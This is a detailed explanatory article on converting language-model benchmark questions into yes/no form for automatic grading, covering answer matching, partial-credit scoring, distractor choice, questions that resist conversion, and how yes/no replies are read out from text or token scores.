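# Converting benchmark questions into yes/no questions for automatic grading of language models

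## Why free answers are hard to grade and what yes/no questions promise

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions, an answer key, and a rule for marking a model's replies against the key. The score is usually the share of questions the model gets right. Researchers may run a benchmark with thousands of questions on a hundred models, so they usually have a program mark the replies, which is called automatic grading. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends such tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators, adds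 that automatic grading copes with large volumes and treats different models consistently.

Programs grade some kinds of answers far better than others, so benchmark builders often change the question. They take an original question, which may ask for an answer in the model's own words or a choice from a list, and replace it with one or more converted questions that a model can answer with yes or no.

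### One question in five formats

The running example is a school science question from *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025): Heat, light and sound are all different forms of what? The answer is energy.

| Format | What the model receives | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Free response | Heat, light and sound are all different forms of what? | Energy, in any wording |
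| Single-answer multiple choice | The same question, with the options (A) fuel, (B) energy, (C) matter, (D) electricity | B |
| Select all that apply | Which of these are forms of energy? (A) heat, (B) light, (C) sound, (D) oxygen | A, B and C |
| Yes/no or true/false | Are heat, light and sound all forms of energy? | Yes |
| Per-option true/false | Four separate questions: are heat, light and sound all forms of fuel? Of energy? Of matter? Of electricity? | No, yes, no, no |

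In free response, which educators call constructed response, the model sees only the question. In single-answer multiple choice, it also sees a list of options, one of which is correct. The others are distractors, wrong answers meant to seem plausible.

A select-all-that-apply question can have several correct options, so the table has to reverse the example. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* (Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) describes two versions that examiners use. "Pick-N" questions state how many options are correct. "Multiple true-false" questions omit this number and require candidates to mark every statement as true or false.

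*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines a yes/no question as one that asks for a judgment on a single statement and allows only two replies. True/false questions differ only in the wording of the reply. Per-option conversion turns each option of a multiple-choice or select-all question into a separate yes/no question, and the model receives these one at a time. The model therefore cannot compare two options, such as "energy" and "fuel", and pick the better one, whereas a student answering a multiple true-false question has all the statements on the same page.

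### Grading as a test of membership

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe grading as a test of set membership. Let A be the set of all texts that correctly answer a question Q, and let R be the model's reply, which could be any text of finite length. The grader has to decide whether R belongs to A.

For the science question, A contains "energy", "Energy.", "they're all kinds of energy" and endless other paraphrases, so nobody can list every member. The boundary of A is also less clear than the formal account assumes. Heat, light and sound are all physical phenomena, and people can sense all three. A teacher might accept "physical phenomena" or might reply that the question was obviously about energy, and someone has to decide whether it counts before a program can apply that decision.

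String matching, the oldest automatic method, checks a reply against a short list of reference answers. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition in which a reply is an exact match if and only if it appears on that list. This works when a question has one correct answer and one way to write it, but otherwise it fails easily. In the paper's examples from a reading-comprehension dataset, a system gets no credit for answering "Napoleon" when asked whose army liberated Warsaw, because the key has "Napoleon's", or for giving a rise in sea level as 0.5–1.4 m when the key has 50–140 cm. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) lists similar errors with synonyms, such as "a medical practitioner" where the key has "physician".

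A softer measure, token F1, gives credit for shared words. It equals twice the number of words the two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. If the reference is "energy", the correct reply "they are all forms of energy" has one shared word and seven words in total, so it scores 2/7, or 0.29. The wrong reply "not energy" scores 2/3, or 0.67, which is more than twice as high.

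Partly correct answers are also hard to grade because leaving something out and adding something are different faults. Bulian and colleagues cite a question about the weather in Southern California with the reference answer "infrequent rain". The reply "rain" omits the essential word "infrequent" but still gets an F1 of 0.67. In another example, the reference is "location", and a reply that correctly and helpfully specifies the location scores only 0.14. A sensible marker would accept a reply that improves on the reference and reject one that omits something essential. Counting shared words cannot distinguish the two, because the score is the same whichever answer is the reference.

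A longer list of accepted answers helps, but the benchmark's builders have to think of the answers first. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, noticed gaps in their answer key only because many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which the key lacked. When an expert then reviewed the Kiswahili questions, most of the edits added valid answers that the automated drafting had missed. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) acknowledges that grading by fixed rules will penalise some valid claims that its authors did not anticipate.

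Mathematical answers are easier for programs to grade, because software can often establish that two formulas are equal. But a correct answer can still be hard to match to the reference. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, give the example of a reference answer written as a union of two intervals, (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), which a model could correctly give as "all real numbers except −4". Some benchmarks avoid this problem by admitting only questions whose answers are numbers or expressions that algebra software can read, but Luong and colleagues note that this narrows the range of questions.

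In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) call the general difficulty of grading free answers the "Key Problem". Many different sentences can express the same idea, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being tested. Biderman and colleagues sort the ways of dealing with this problem into three groups. Benchmark builders can pay people to grade the answers, which is slow and expensive and still leaves room for human error. They can have a model do the grading, for instance by answer matching, in which a second model decides whether an answer means the same as the reference. Or they can restrict the possible answers until a mechanical check is enough.

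Multiple choice is the most common restriction. The model receives Q together with one correct answer, a, and several distractors, and the program marks the reply correct only if it is a. This reduces the many possible correct answers to one listed option. Balepur and colleagues trace the format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914. The US Army tried it at scale in 1917, but scoring by hand remained the bottleneck until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on scoring machines.

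A yes/no question restricts the possible replies as far as it can, to two. Suppose the converted question is "Is *a* a correct answer to *Q*?" The correct reply is yes if *a* ∈ *A* and no otherwise. The builder determines in advance whether each of a handful of chosen answers belongs to *A*, and the model has to determine this during the test. The program then only has to compare the model's one-word reply with the correct one.

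### Disputes over partial credit

Questions with several correct answers are hard to grade even when a program can read the reply perfectly. In the select-all version of the example, heat, light and sound are correct and oxygen is not. If one model chooses heat and light and another chooses all four options, each has made one mistake, but their scores depend on which of the common scoring rules is used.

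| Scoring rule | "Heat, light" | "Heat, light, sound, oxygen" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: credit only for the complete correct set | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the correct options chosen, but zero if any wrong option is chosen | 0.67 | 0 |
| Jaccard index: options in both the reply and the key, divided by options in either | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Share of the four options judged correctly | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Vietnam's official scale for four true/false statements | 0.50 | 0.50 |

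The second rule comes from *SPM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on scanning probe microscopy. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports both exact match and the Jaccard index for the same replies. These rules differ in how much credit they give, and they also rank the two models differently. The first model wins clearly under the *SPM-Bench* rule, but the second scores higher under the Jaccard index.

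The right way to grade depends on what the answers are for. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) includes questions about the subsidiary hazard classes of a chemical. It gives k/n for finding k of n correct answers and subtracts a penalty for extra answers. Someone labelling a container might reasonably think a missed hazard is worse than an unnecessary warning. But a test of whether a student understands the subject shouldn't be as lenient about ticking every box.

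Educators have not agreed on how to score select-all questions either. Kanzow and colleagues collected 41 scoring rules from the literature on the two select-all formats. When they used these rules to re-mark old dental examinations, the average mark varied widely with the rule. All the German dental schools surveyed in *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations* marked single-choice questions simply as right or wrong, but they had no common method for questions with several answers.

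Per-option conversion settles the dispute only if every converted question counts separately, since each answer is then either right or wrong. Giving one mark for the original question requires a rule for combining those answers. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule in Vietnam's school-leaving examination. Since 2025, one part of most exam papers has grouped true/false statements in fours, and candidates earn 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points for getting none, one, two, three or four of them right. Each statement is marked mechanically, but the ministry had to decide how much credit a partly correct group should earn. Three correct judgments out of four earn half the credit, where simple proportion would give three quarters.

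### The case for conversion

Researchers who convert questions usually give a practical reason. *R-Bench* (2025) turned analytical and fill-in-the-blank questions into single-choice ones so that a program could mark them accurately. *MSQA* (Cheung, Shen and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,757 long-answer questions in materials science. Marking the long answers with an advanced model was costly, so the researchers derived an equal number of true/false questions from the same material and had a program look for the word YES or NO in each reply.

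Behind such decisions lies an argument with four premises, which builders seldom write out in full:

1. Machines cannot reliably grade free answers.
2. Machines can grade yes/no answers without dispute.
3. Scoring can remove the effects of guessing and of answering habits.
4. The converted question tests the same ability as the original.

If all four premises hold, conversion makes a benchmark's grades reliable without losing anything that matters. The argument needs all four, and the following sections test them. The first premise provides the motive, because there is little reason to convert if machines can grade free answers well enough. How far it holds may change over time, because machine graders improve along with the models they grade.

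The second premise does not always hold, because a reply to a yes/no question may contain neither word. One question in Bulian and colleagues' collection is whether Nikola Tesla graduated from university. The answer key has "no", but the reply was "He never graduated from the university", so string matching gave it zero.

Premise 3 is necessary because a model can easily get a yes/no question right by luck. Random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right on average, compared with a quarter of questions with four options. A model that always says yes will also score well on a test where most of the answers are yes. As a precaution, *Exploring Hallucination of Large Multimodal Models in Video Understanding* (2025), a benchmark for models that watch video, includes two versions of every yes/no question, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no.

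The fourth premise matters most, and a grading program cannot ensure that it holds. In the free-response version of the science question, the model has to produce the word "energy", whereas the yes/no version supplies the word and the model only has to agree. The difference can be larger. One long-answer question in *MSQA* asks what structural transitions a certain compound undergoes as the liquid around it shrinks to below a micrometre, and the reference answer describes two stages and the causes of each. The true/false question that Cheung and colleagues print beside it asks only whether the compound becomes denser at the smallest scale because of enhanced solubility. A model could answer that correctly without knowing that there was a first stage. NAAIMES warns more generally that the decision to automate grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can readily score and away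 from the ability they set out to measure.

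## Methods of turning a question into yes/no questions

A yes/no question needs a proposed answer for the model to accept or reject. The answer key supplies the right answers, but benchmark builders have to get wrong answers elsewhere, and they differ in where they find them and how many they use. Those choices largely determine whether the converted question still tests what the original did.

### Asking about every option

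Per-option conversion turns a multiple-choice question into one yes/no question for each option, using all the wrong answers the original already contains. Each new question combines the original question with one option, and the correct reply is yes if the original key lists that option and no if it doesn't.

A question with *k* options and one correct answer becomes *k* yes/no questions, one with the answer yes and *k* − 1 with the answer no. A benchmark of 1,000 four-option questions becomes 4,000 yes/no questions, 3,000 of which have the answer no. A select-all question gives one yes for each correct option, so the version with heat, light, sound and oxygen gives three yeses and one no.

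One simple method is to put a question and one candidate answer side by side and treat the pair as a statement that is either true or false. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), a study of how models represent truth internally, does this with three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, which covers subjects from science to the humanities and professional knowledge. A builder could instead rewrite the pair as a full sentence, such as "Heat, light and sound are all forms of energy". This reads better, but somebody has to write it, and the rewriting can change the original meaning.

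Some conversions are similar but keep the other options in view. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) gives the model an MMLU question with all its options, fills in a letter as if the model had chosen it, and asks, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" It does this with both right and wrong letters for every question, and takes the result from the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. Because the model sees all the options, it can compare them before answering, which per-option conversion rules out.

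Researchers first became interested in judging each option separately as a way to train models. *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?* (2020) proposed splitting a question with *k* options into *k* binary tasks, so that a model would learn whether each option was correct in itself. A model that learns by choosing from a list only needs to tell the right option from the others on that list, so what it learns depends on how hard the others are.

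### Getting one choice back

When a model answers yes or no for each option separately, its answers may not identify a single choice. It might answer yes to both "energy" and "fuel", or no to all four options. Researchers who want one answer can compare the probability the model assigns to "yes" for each option and select the option with the highest probability.

Suppose the probabilities of yes are 0.30 for fuel, 0.45 for energy, 0.05 for matter and 0.35 for electricity. They need not sum to one, because each comes from a separate question. Every probability is below one half, so the model's four answers are all no, and the one about energy is wrong. But energy has the highest probability, so the recombined answer is correct.

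Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *Two is Better than Many?*, trained models on yes/no labels and recombined the results in this way. They compared this with the usual training method on the same two models, RoBERTa Large and DeBERTa Large, which are older and much smaller than current chat models. Both methods process each option separately with the question. They differ in how they turn the model's raw scores into probabilities:

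- The usual method gives option *i* one score, *sᵢ*, and divides e^*sᵢ* by the sum of the same quantity over all the options. The resulting probabilities sum to one across the list, and training raises the probability of the correct option at the expense of the rest.
- The yes/no method gives each option a score for yes and a score for no, and converts that pair into a probability of yes, *pᵢ*. If option *c* is correct, training minimises −log *p꜀* − Σ log(1 − *pᵢ*), where the sum runs over the wrong options. Each wrong option is thus penalised for its own probability of yes, whatever the others receive.

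The yes/no method also handles several correct answers without any change except to the labels.

The yes/no format did better on most of the datasets. On QASC, a set of science questions with eight options, RoBERTa's validation accuracy rose from 53.5% to 57.2%, and DeBERTa's from 74.4% to 75.3%. But both models did worse on three datasets. Two of these, PIQA and CICERO v1, have nearly identical right and wrong options. One PIQA question asks how to separate egg whites from the yolk with a water bottle. Both solutions press the bottle against the yolk, but one then releases it, which creates suction, and the other keeps pushing. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that direct comparison helps a model find such small differences. The options in the third dataset, Social IQA, aren't especially similar, so they suggest that complicated social situations also call for comparison, which is plausible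 but rests on one dataset.

Their results also show how often recombining yes/no judgments into a single answer can hide errors in those judgments. The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy after yes/no training, first when a program picks the most probable option and then when the model must judge every option correctly.

| Dataset | Options per question | Most probable option is correct | Every option judged correctly |
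|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (endings for a description) | 4 | 95.5% | 79.1% |
| PIQA (physical know-how) | 2 | 86.1% | 51.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 83.3% | 52.7% |
| Social IQA | 3 | 80.3% | 52.8% |
| QASC | 8 | 75.3% | 43.1% |

On QASC, the model rejected all eight options for 37% of questions. On PIQA, it accepted both solutions in 26% of cases and rejected both in 19%. Comparing the two probabilities still gave the right solution in roughly three quarters of those cases, which is why the recombined score is so much higher. A benchmark that reports only recombined accuracy therefore still measures how well a model chooses between options, even though the model answered only yes/no questions.

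### One right answer and one wrong answer

Many researchers keep only one distractor, so that "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) wanted to test whether Anthropic's models could judge an answer without comparing it with others. Ordinary multiple choice couldn't show this, because a model only has to compare the listed options. They first tried replacing the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. The change can also make a question ambiguous or impossible if the original had no uniquely correct answer.

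They then switched to true/false questions. Applied to the science example, their prompt consists of:

1. The original question, after the label "Question".
2. One answer, such as "energy", after the label "Proposed Answer".
3. The words "Is the proposed answer", followed by two choices, (A) True and (B) False.
4. An unfinished line, "The proposed answer is", which the model completes with (A) or (B).

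Each original question appears twice, once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option that the researchers drew at random. The model still replies with a letter, so the format is still multiple choice, but the two options are now verdicts on the proposed answer.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) converted 22 language datasets to a binary form for *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of whether a strong model can learn from labels that a weaker one produces. The conversion let them treat all the datasets alike. They turned each question with *k* candidate answers into a set of question–answer pairs, labeled 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. They kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers per question, so a question with one correct answer contributed one right pair and one wrong pair. If one label still made up more than 55% of a dataset, they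 randomly dropped examples until the labels were balanced. They also gave the models a final layer with two outputs, so nobody had to interpret a written reply.

Reducing answers to two labels can remove distinctions. In ANLI, one of the datasets, a model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Burns and colleagues merged the last two categories. A model can do well on the merged version without distinguishing statements the passage contradicts from those it leaves open.

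Keeping a single distractor also loses information. If a model confuses energy with fuel, but not with matter or electricity, there is a one-in-three chance that the distractor kept is the one that exposes its mistake. These effects of chance average out across thousands of questions, but the result for any one question is weaker evidence of the model's knowledge.

*Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) uses the same pair of questions and gives credit only if the model gets both right. For the capital of France, the model has to accept Paris and reject a wrong option such as Berlin. The rule is meant to keep the difficulty as close as possible to that of multiple choice.

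### Questions without options

A short-answer question has no wrong options to reuse, so the person converting it has to supply a wrong answer. A problem about six boxes of seven pencils could become "Is the answer 42?", where the correct reply is yes, or "Is the answer 87?", where it is no. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) does this with problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. The researchers chose each wrong number at random from those with as many digits as the right answer. For bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, they drew the wrong answer from a list of options.

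They also tried a statement in place of a question ("The answer of the question is 42"), and "yes or no" in place of "true or false". A model can reply without doing any arithmetic when the prompt already contains a number, and the models tended to choose true or false before working out the problem. The researchers therefore added a second version of the instruction, which told the models to solve the problem first.

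When an answer is a paragraph long, the builder must choose which facts to test, because the converted question can cover only one or two of them. Cheung and colleagues made the true/false questions for *MSQA* to reduce grading costs, and a language model wrote the first drafts. Many of these questions included so much detail that they gave the answer away, and far too many had the answer "True". They were also too simple, often because they lost distinctions such as the one between an exact value and an approximate one.

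To correct this, Cheung and colleagues fixed the answer before the model wrote each question, which produced 878 true questions and 879 false ones. They also told the model to use phrases such as "around" or "more than" when a number's exact value didn't matter, and to leave out details that made the question longer but not harder. Fixing the answer in advance guarantees the balance, but the effect of the two instructions depends on how well the model follows them.

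*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) uses four question formats and grades them in two ways. For true/false and multiple-choice questions, a program extracts the answer from each reply and passes the reply to a model only if it is unclear or contradictory. All fill-in-the-blank and open answers go to a panel of three models, because matching their wording is "often too brittle".

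### Polling a model about a picture

Some benchmarks ask yes/no questions about individual facts instead of asking for a whole description. A model that can process images may describe objects that aren't in a picture, which researchers call object hallucination. The older measure of this, CHAIR, is the share of objects in a model's caption that are absent from the image. Calculating it requires elaborate rules for finding objects in free text, and the result depends on how the request is worded. For one model, LLaVA, the share was 10.5% when researchers asked for a short caption and 18.8% when they asked for a brief description.

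Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced POPE, which instead puts questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They wrote that they could identify the answers "without complex parsing rules", although some replies turned out to contain neither word. They built the test as follows:

1. They picked 500 images at random from MSCOCO, a collection in which people have labelled the objects, taking only images with more than three labelled objects.
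2. For each image they wrote three questions about objects that were present.
3. They added three questions about absent objects, and did this in three different ways to make three versions of the test. In the random version, they drew the absent objects at random. In the popular version, they took the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection but missing from this image. In the adversarial version, they took missing objects that most often appear together with the ones present.

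If a picture shows a laptop and a mouse but no keyboard, the adversarial version might include the question "Is there a keyboard in the picture?" If nobody has labelled the objects in an image, segmentation software can supply the labels.

Li and colleagues report that POPE is more stable than caption scoring with CHAIR. Across four wordings for each method, LLaVA's POPE score had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for CHAIR. This is weaker evidence than it looks because LLaVA said yes to at least 95% of the questions in every version of POPE, and a model that always says yes gets the same score however the question is worded.

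They also checked whether the poll agreed with which objects models mention unprompted in captions. InstructBLIP, the best of the models, answered no for 1,303 objects, none of which appeared in its captions. It answered yes for all 664 objects that its captions mentioned. For another model, MiniGPT-4, five of 1,445 rejected objects appeared in captions, and 961 of 1,034 mentioned objects got a yes. So the two methods rarely contradict each other. But the comparison leaves out objects that a model wrongly says are present when asked but would never have mentioned in a caption. Only the poll counts these as errors, so the two methods measure somewhat different failings.

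### Writing the questions by hand

For *MME*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote two new questions for every image instead of converting existing ones. The answer to one is yes and the answer to the other is no, and each is followed by "Please answer yes or no." For a photograph of a down jacket, one question might be whether it is suitable for cold weather and the other whether it is suitable for hot weather. For a film still with a red box around a face, both questions ask whether the actor has a certain name, with a different name in each.

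The benchmark has 14 parts, including counting objects, translating text and reading computer code. Together they contain 1,187 images and 2,374 questions. Landmarks, scenes and artworks have 200 images each, while arithmetic, translation and code have only 20 each. Writing questions by hand limits the size of a test, but it let Fu and colleagues avoid reusing public questions that might have been in models' training data.

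The benchmark uses yes/no answers because open answers need marking by people or by a model, which can be inaccurate or subjective, whereas counting yeses and noes is "accurate and objective". Multiple choice was also tried, but the models of the time were found to be possibly unable to follow the more complicated instructions. Pairing the questions also helps to identify guessing, since a model that gets both right is less likely to be guessing, and the benchmark gives separate credit for getting both right.

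A handwritten pair of questions can isolate one fact much more precisely than a pair made with a randomly drawn distractor. The two jacket questions share the picture and the subject, so a model that answers both correctly has probably connected the jacket with warmth. However, the writer decides how close the false question is to the truth, so two writers could produce tests of quite different difficulty from the same photographs.

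### Questions that resist conversion

Some multiple-choice questions depend on their options in ways that a mechanical conversion breaks. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, used a set of criteria for recognising them. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model by rewarding answers that a program can check. Developers often turn multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones for this purpose, and the criteria tell a model which questions to exclude. A question counts as not convertible if:

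- it contains a phrase such as "Which of the following", "EXCEPT", "NOT true" or "All of the above";
- finding the answer means comparing the options to see which is best, as in "best describes" or "best explains";
- the answer depends entirely on the choices given;
- it refers to figures, graphs or tables that form part of the options.

A convertible question is complete in itself and has a clear, specific answer whether or not the reader sees the options.

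These criteria are for conversion to short answers, and yes/no conversion fails on slightly different questions. For example, the instructions include "Which of the following is a fruit?", which makes a poor short-answer question because it has too many correct answers without its options. But a yes/no question includes the option, so "Is an apple a fruit?" is clear. The builder only has to rewrite the stem, because "Which of the following is a fruit? Proposed answer: an apple" refers to a list that the model can't see.

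"EXCEPT" questions need more care because they reverse the labels. For example, "All of these are forms of energy EXCEPT" has the options heat, light, sound and oxygen, and the correct answer is oxygen. If the builder rewrites each option as "Is this a form of energy?" but keeps the original labels, the key will be wrong for all four questions. Reversing the labels gives three yeses and one no, whereas an ordinary question gives one yes and three noes.

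"All of the above" makes the answer key misleading when each option becomes a separate yes/no question. Suppose a question about forms of energy has the options heat, light, sound and "all of the above", and the last is correct. The conversion labels heat "no" because it isn't the listed answer, although heat is a form of energy. A model that correctly answers "yes" then loses a mark. To fix this, the benchmark's builder has to drop the fourth option and change the other three labels to "yes".

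Questions that ask "which best describes" are harder to repair. Suppose a question asks which option best describes heat, light and sound, and the options include "forms of energy" and "things people can sense". Both are true, and "forms of energy" is the correct answer only because it is the better description. If a model is asked separately whether people can sense heat, light and sound, it should say yes, but the answer key would mark that wrong. Adding "best" to the converted question doesn't help much, because the model would have to guess which alternatives the examiner had in mind. By contrast, the instructions give "What is the most likely diagnosis?" as an example of a convertible question. Its answer doesn't depend on the listed options, because it is compared with every possible diagnosis.

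Questions can have the same problem without containing the word "best". One CommonsenseQA question asks: the thin film seemed fragile, but for its intended purpose it was actually nearly what? The official answer is "indestructible", but the model that Ghosal and colleagues trained chose "unbreakable". They note that some of their model's wrong answers are just as plausible as the official ones. A search for particular phrases would miss these questions, so someone has to read the options.

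Options that combine several statements are another obstacle. The instructions for building *SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark of graduate-level questions, describe numbering a set of statements and offering choices such as "I and II" or "II and III". If I and II are both true, the option "I" alone is true but incomplete, so a yes/no question about it has no obvious answer. Asking about each numbered statement separately and ignoring the combinations is better.

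*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law examinations, converts in the opposite direction, turning true/false questions into multiple-choice ones to use one measure across formats. It groups two to five statements into a question, and each option gives a verdict on every statement. Two statements have four possible sets of verdicts and five have 32, and in each case only one set is correct.

It isn't clear how much harm unsuitable questions do in practice. Guo and colleagues trained two models on converted medical questions, with and without the ones that failed the criteria. When those were removed, average accuracy on five medical tests went from 40.8% to 40.9% for one model and from 50.5% to 50.9% for the other. But training can tolerate some bad examples, while each faulty question in a benchmark lowers the scores of models that answer it properly.

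### How wrong answers set the difficulty

When the answer to a converted question is no, its difficulty depends mostly on how tempting the proposed answer is. POPE shows this unusually clearly because the questions about present objects are the same in all three of its versions. The table shows how often InstructBLIP was right about each type of object. Li and colleagues report the overall accuracy and the figures for present objects. The figures for absent objects follow from these because there are equal numbers of present and absent objects.

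| How the absent objects were chosen | Correct about present objects | Correct about absent objects | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.9% | 83.5% | 88.7% |
| By frequency in the collection | 93.9% | 68.8% | 81.4% |
| By co-occurrence with present objects | 93.3% | 55.4% | 74.4% |

The accuracy differs by more than 14 points with the same model and the same pictures. A score on a yes/no benchmark therefore means little unless the reader knows how the builder chose the false answers.

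Choosing the wrong answer at random tends to make questions easy. In the problem about six boxes of seven pencils, 87 has the right number of digits, but a model could reject it because six times a whole number can't be odd. The number 13, which a pupil gets by adding instead of multiplying, would be a better test of understanding.

Guo and colleagues measured how tempting a distractor is by having a model attempt each question eight times. A distractor's strength is its share of the model's wrong answers. If the model gets the science question wrong five times, choosing fuel four times and electricity once, fuel has a strength of 0.8, electricity 0.2, and matter zero.

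They then trained models on two-option questions, keeping either the strongest or the weakest distractor, and tested them on questions with ten options. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% after training with the strongest distractors and 49.4% with the weakest, while Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% and 39.9%. With weak distractors, the models soon got many training questions right on every attempt and wrote shorter replies, which suggests that they could find the answer without much reasoning. These results concern training, but a benchmark question that a model can answer so easily would also be a poor test of its ability.

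The most useful distractors for training a model were the ones that same model had been prone to choose. Benchmark builders should be wary of selecting distractors this way, because false answers picked to mislead one model make the test harder for it than for other models.

A model can have particular trouble rejecting its own wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues had their models answer open questions and then asked the models whether each answer was true. They argue that judging these answers can be considerably harder than judging options written by people, because a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it considers correct. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

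Making wrong answers more tempting also increases the risk that some are actually correct. When Guo and colleagues generated new distractors for 5,000 medical questions, a check found 652 candidates, across 222 questions, that meant the same as the correct answer. One was "thiamine", for a question whose correct answer was "vitamin B1", the same substance. Without the check, a yes/no version of that question would have marked models wrong for saying that thiamine was correct.

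## Whether a yes/no answer can be graded without dispute

A program grades a yes/no question by identifying whether the model answered yes or no and comparing that with an answer key. The program may misread a clear reply, and the key may be wrong or may give only one answer where informed people disagree.

### Reading the written reply

A readout is the rule by which a program turns a model's output into a recorded yes or no. One kind, text parsing, searches the written reply for telltale words. *ESC* (2026), a study of models that process both pictures and text, uses this rule for POPE, the benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture:

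1. If the reply starts with "yes" or "no", record that.
2. Otherwise, look for phrases such as "there is no" or "cannot see", which count as no, and "there is a", which counts as yes.
3. Otherwise, take the first "yes" or "no" that appears as a whole word.
4. If nothing matches, record "unknown".

A program that followed these steps literally would record "I don't think there is a chair" as a yes and "He never graduated from the university", a reply about Nikola Tesla, as unknown.

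Researchers then have to decide how to score a reply that can't be read as yes or no. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models understand text shown as an image, counts it as wrong. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counts an uncertain reply as correct only when the picture that goes with the question has been withheld. Guan, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark replies as correct, incorrect or unclear, even though all 1,129 of their questions have the answer yes or no, a format that is supposed to make a model grader unnecessary. GPT-4's grades varied between runs even on its most predictable setting, so they ran it three times and averaged the scores. The results hardly differed from human marking for the two models they checked.

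Parsing also fails much more often for some models than for others, which distorts comparisons. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 97.6% of EuroLLM-1.7B's replies to a set of multiple-choice science questions, compared with 0.0% of Gemma-3-27B's.

Telling the model exactly how to reply avoids most disputes over grading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 replies to multiple-choice questions from eight small models, and compared their readings with those of automatic methods. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which on their scale is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement. Pattern matching scored 98 when the prompt required a fixed form such as "Answer: C", but only 84 when the models reasoned step by step first. People agreed with each other at 99 and 97 in the same two conditions.

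A few replies contradict themselves, so there is no single correct way to read them. One reply contained an argument that most Venus figurines come from Europe, but its final answer was Africa. A yes/no reply could have the same problem if its reasoning supported "no" but it ended with "yes", and the researchers would have to decide whether to grade only the final word.

### Comparing the scores of yes and no

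The other kind of readout ignores the written reply and uses the scores the model gives to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting, greedy decoding, it produces the one with the highest score. A program can compare the scores for "yes" and "no" at the first step and record whichever is higher.

Grading a yes/no answer is difficult because "yes" can be any of several tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that answers questions about pictures, has four tokens for yes and four for no, because capitalizing the word or putting a space before it changes the token. Its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, attaches a space to the word that follows. The prompt ends with a label for the model's turn and a colon, so the answer comes in the middle of a line and begins with a space. The model therefore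 produces " Yes" (token 3869) or " No" (token 1939) rather than the lower-case, spaceless "yes" (3582) or "no" (1217).

In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (October 2026) tried to reproduce a published result on POPE, and their score for LLaVA-1.5-7B came out higher than the baselines they had planned to compare it with. They found a rule in the evaluation code that compared only tokens 3582 and 1217. They then ran the model on all 9,000 POPE questions and logged the first token of each answer. The model produced " Yes" 3,893 times and " No" 5,107 times, but never produced either of the two tokens in the rule.

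They then applied a second rule to the same outputs, comparing the highest score among all four yes tokens with the highest among all four no tokens. The table shows the results for the 3,000 questions of the adversarial version, where the absent objects are ones that often appear with the objects in the picture. The accuracy figures follow from the counts.

| | Eight-token rule | Two-token rule |
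|---|---|---|
| Object present, read as yes | 1,174 | 1,438 |
| Object present, read as no | 326 | 62 |
| Object absent, read as yes | 182 | 842 |
| Object absent, read as no | 1,318 | 658 |
| F1 | 82.21 | 76.08 |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 69.9% |

F1, POPE's main measure, combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model finds). Unlike token F1, which counts shared words, it counts whole questions. If TP is the number of correct yeses, FP the number of wrong yeses and FN the number of wrong noes, then

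F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

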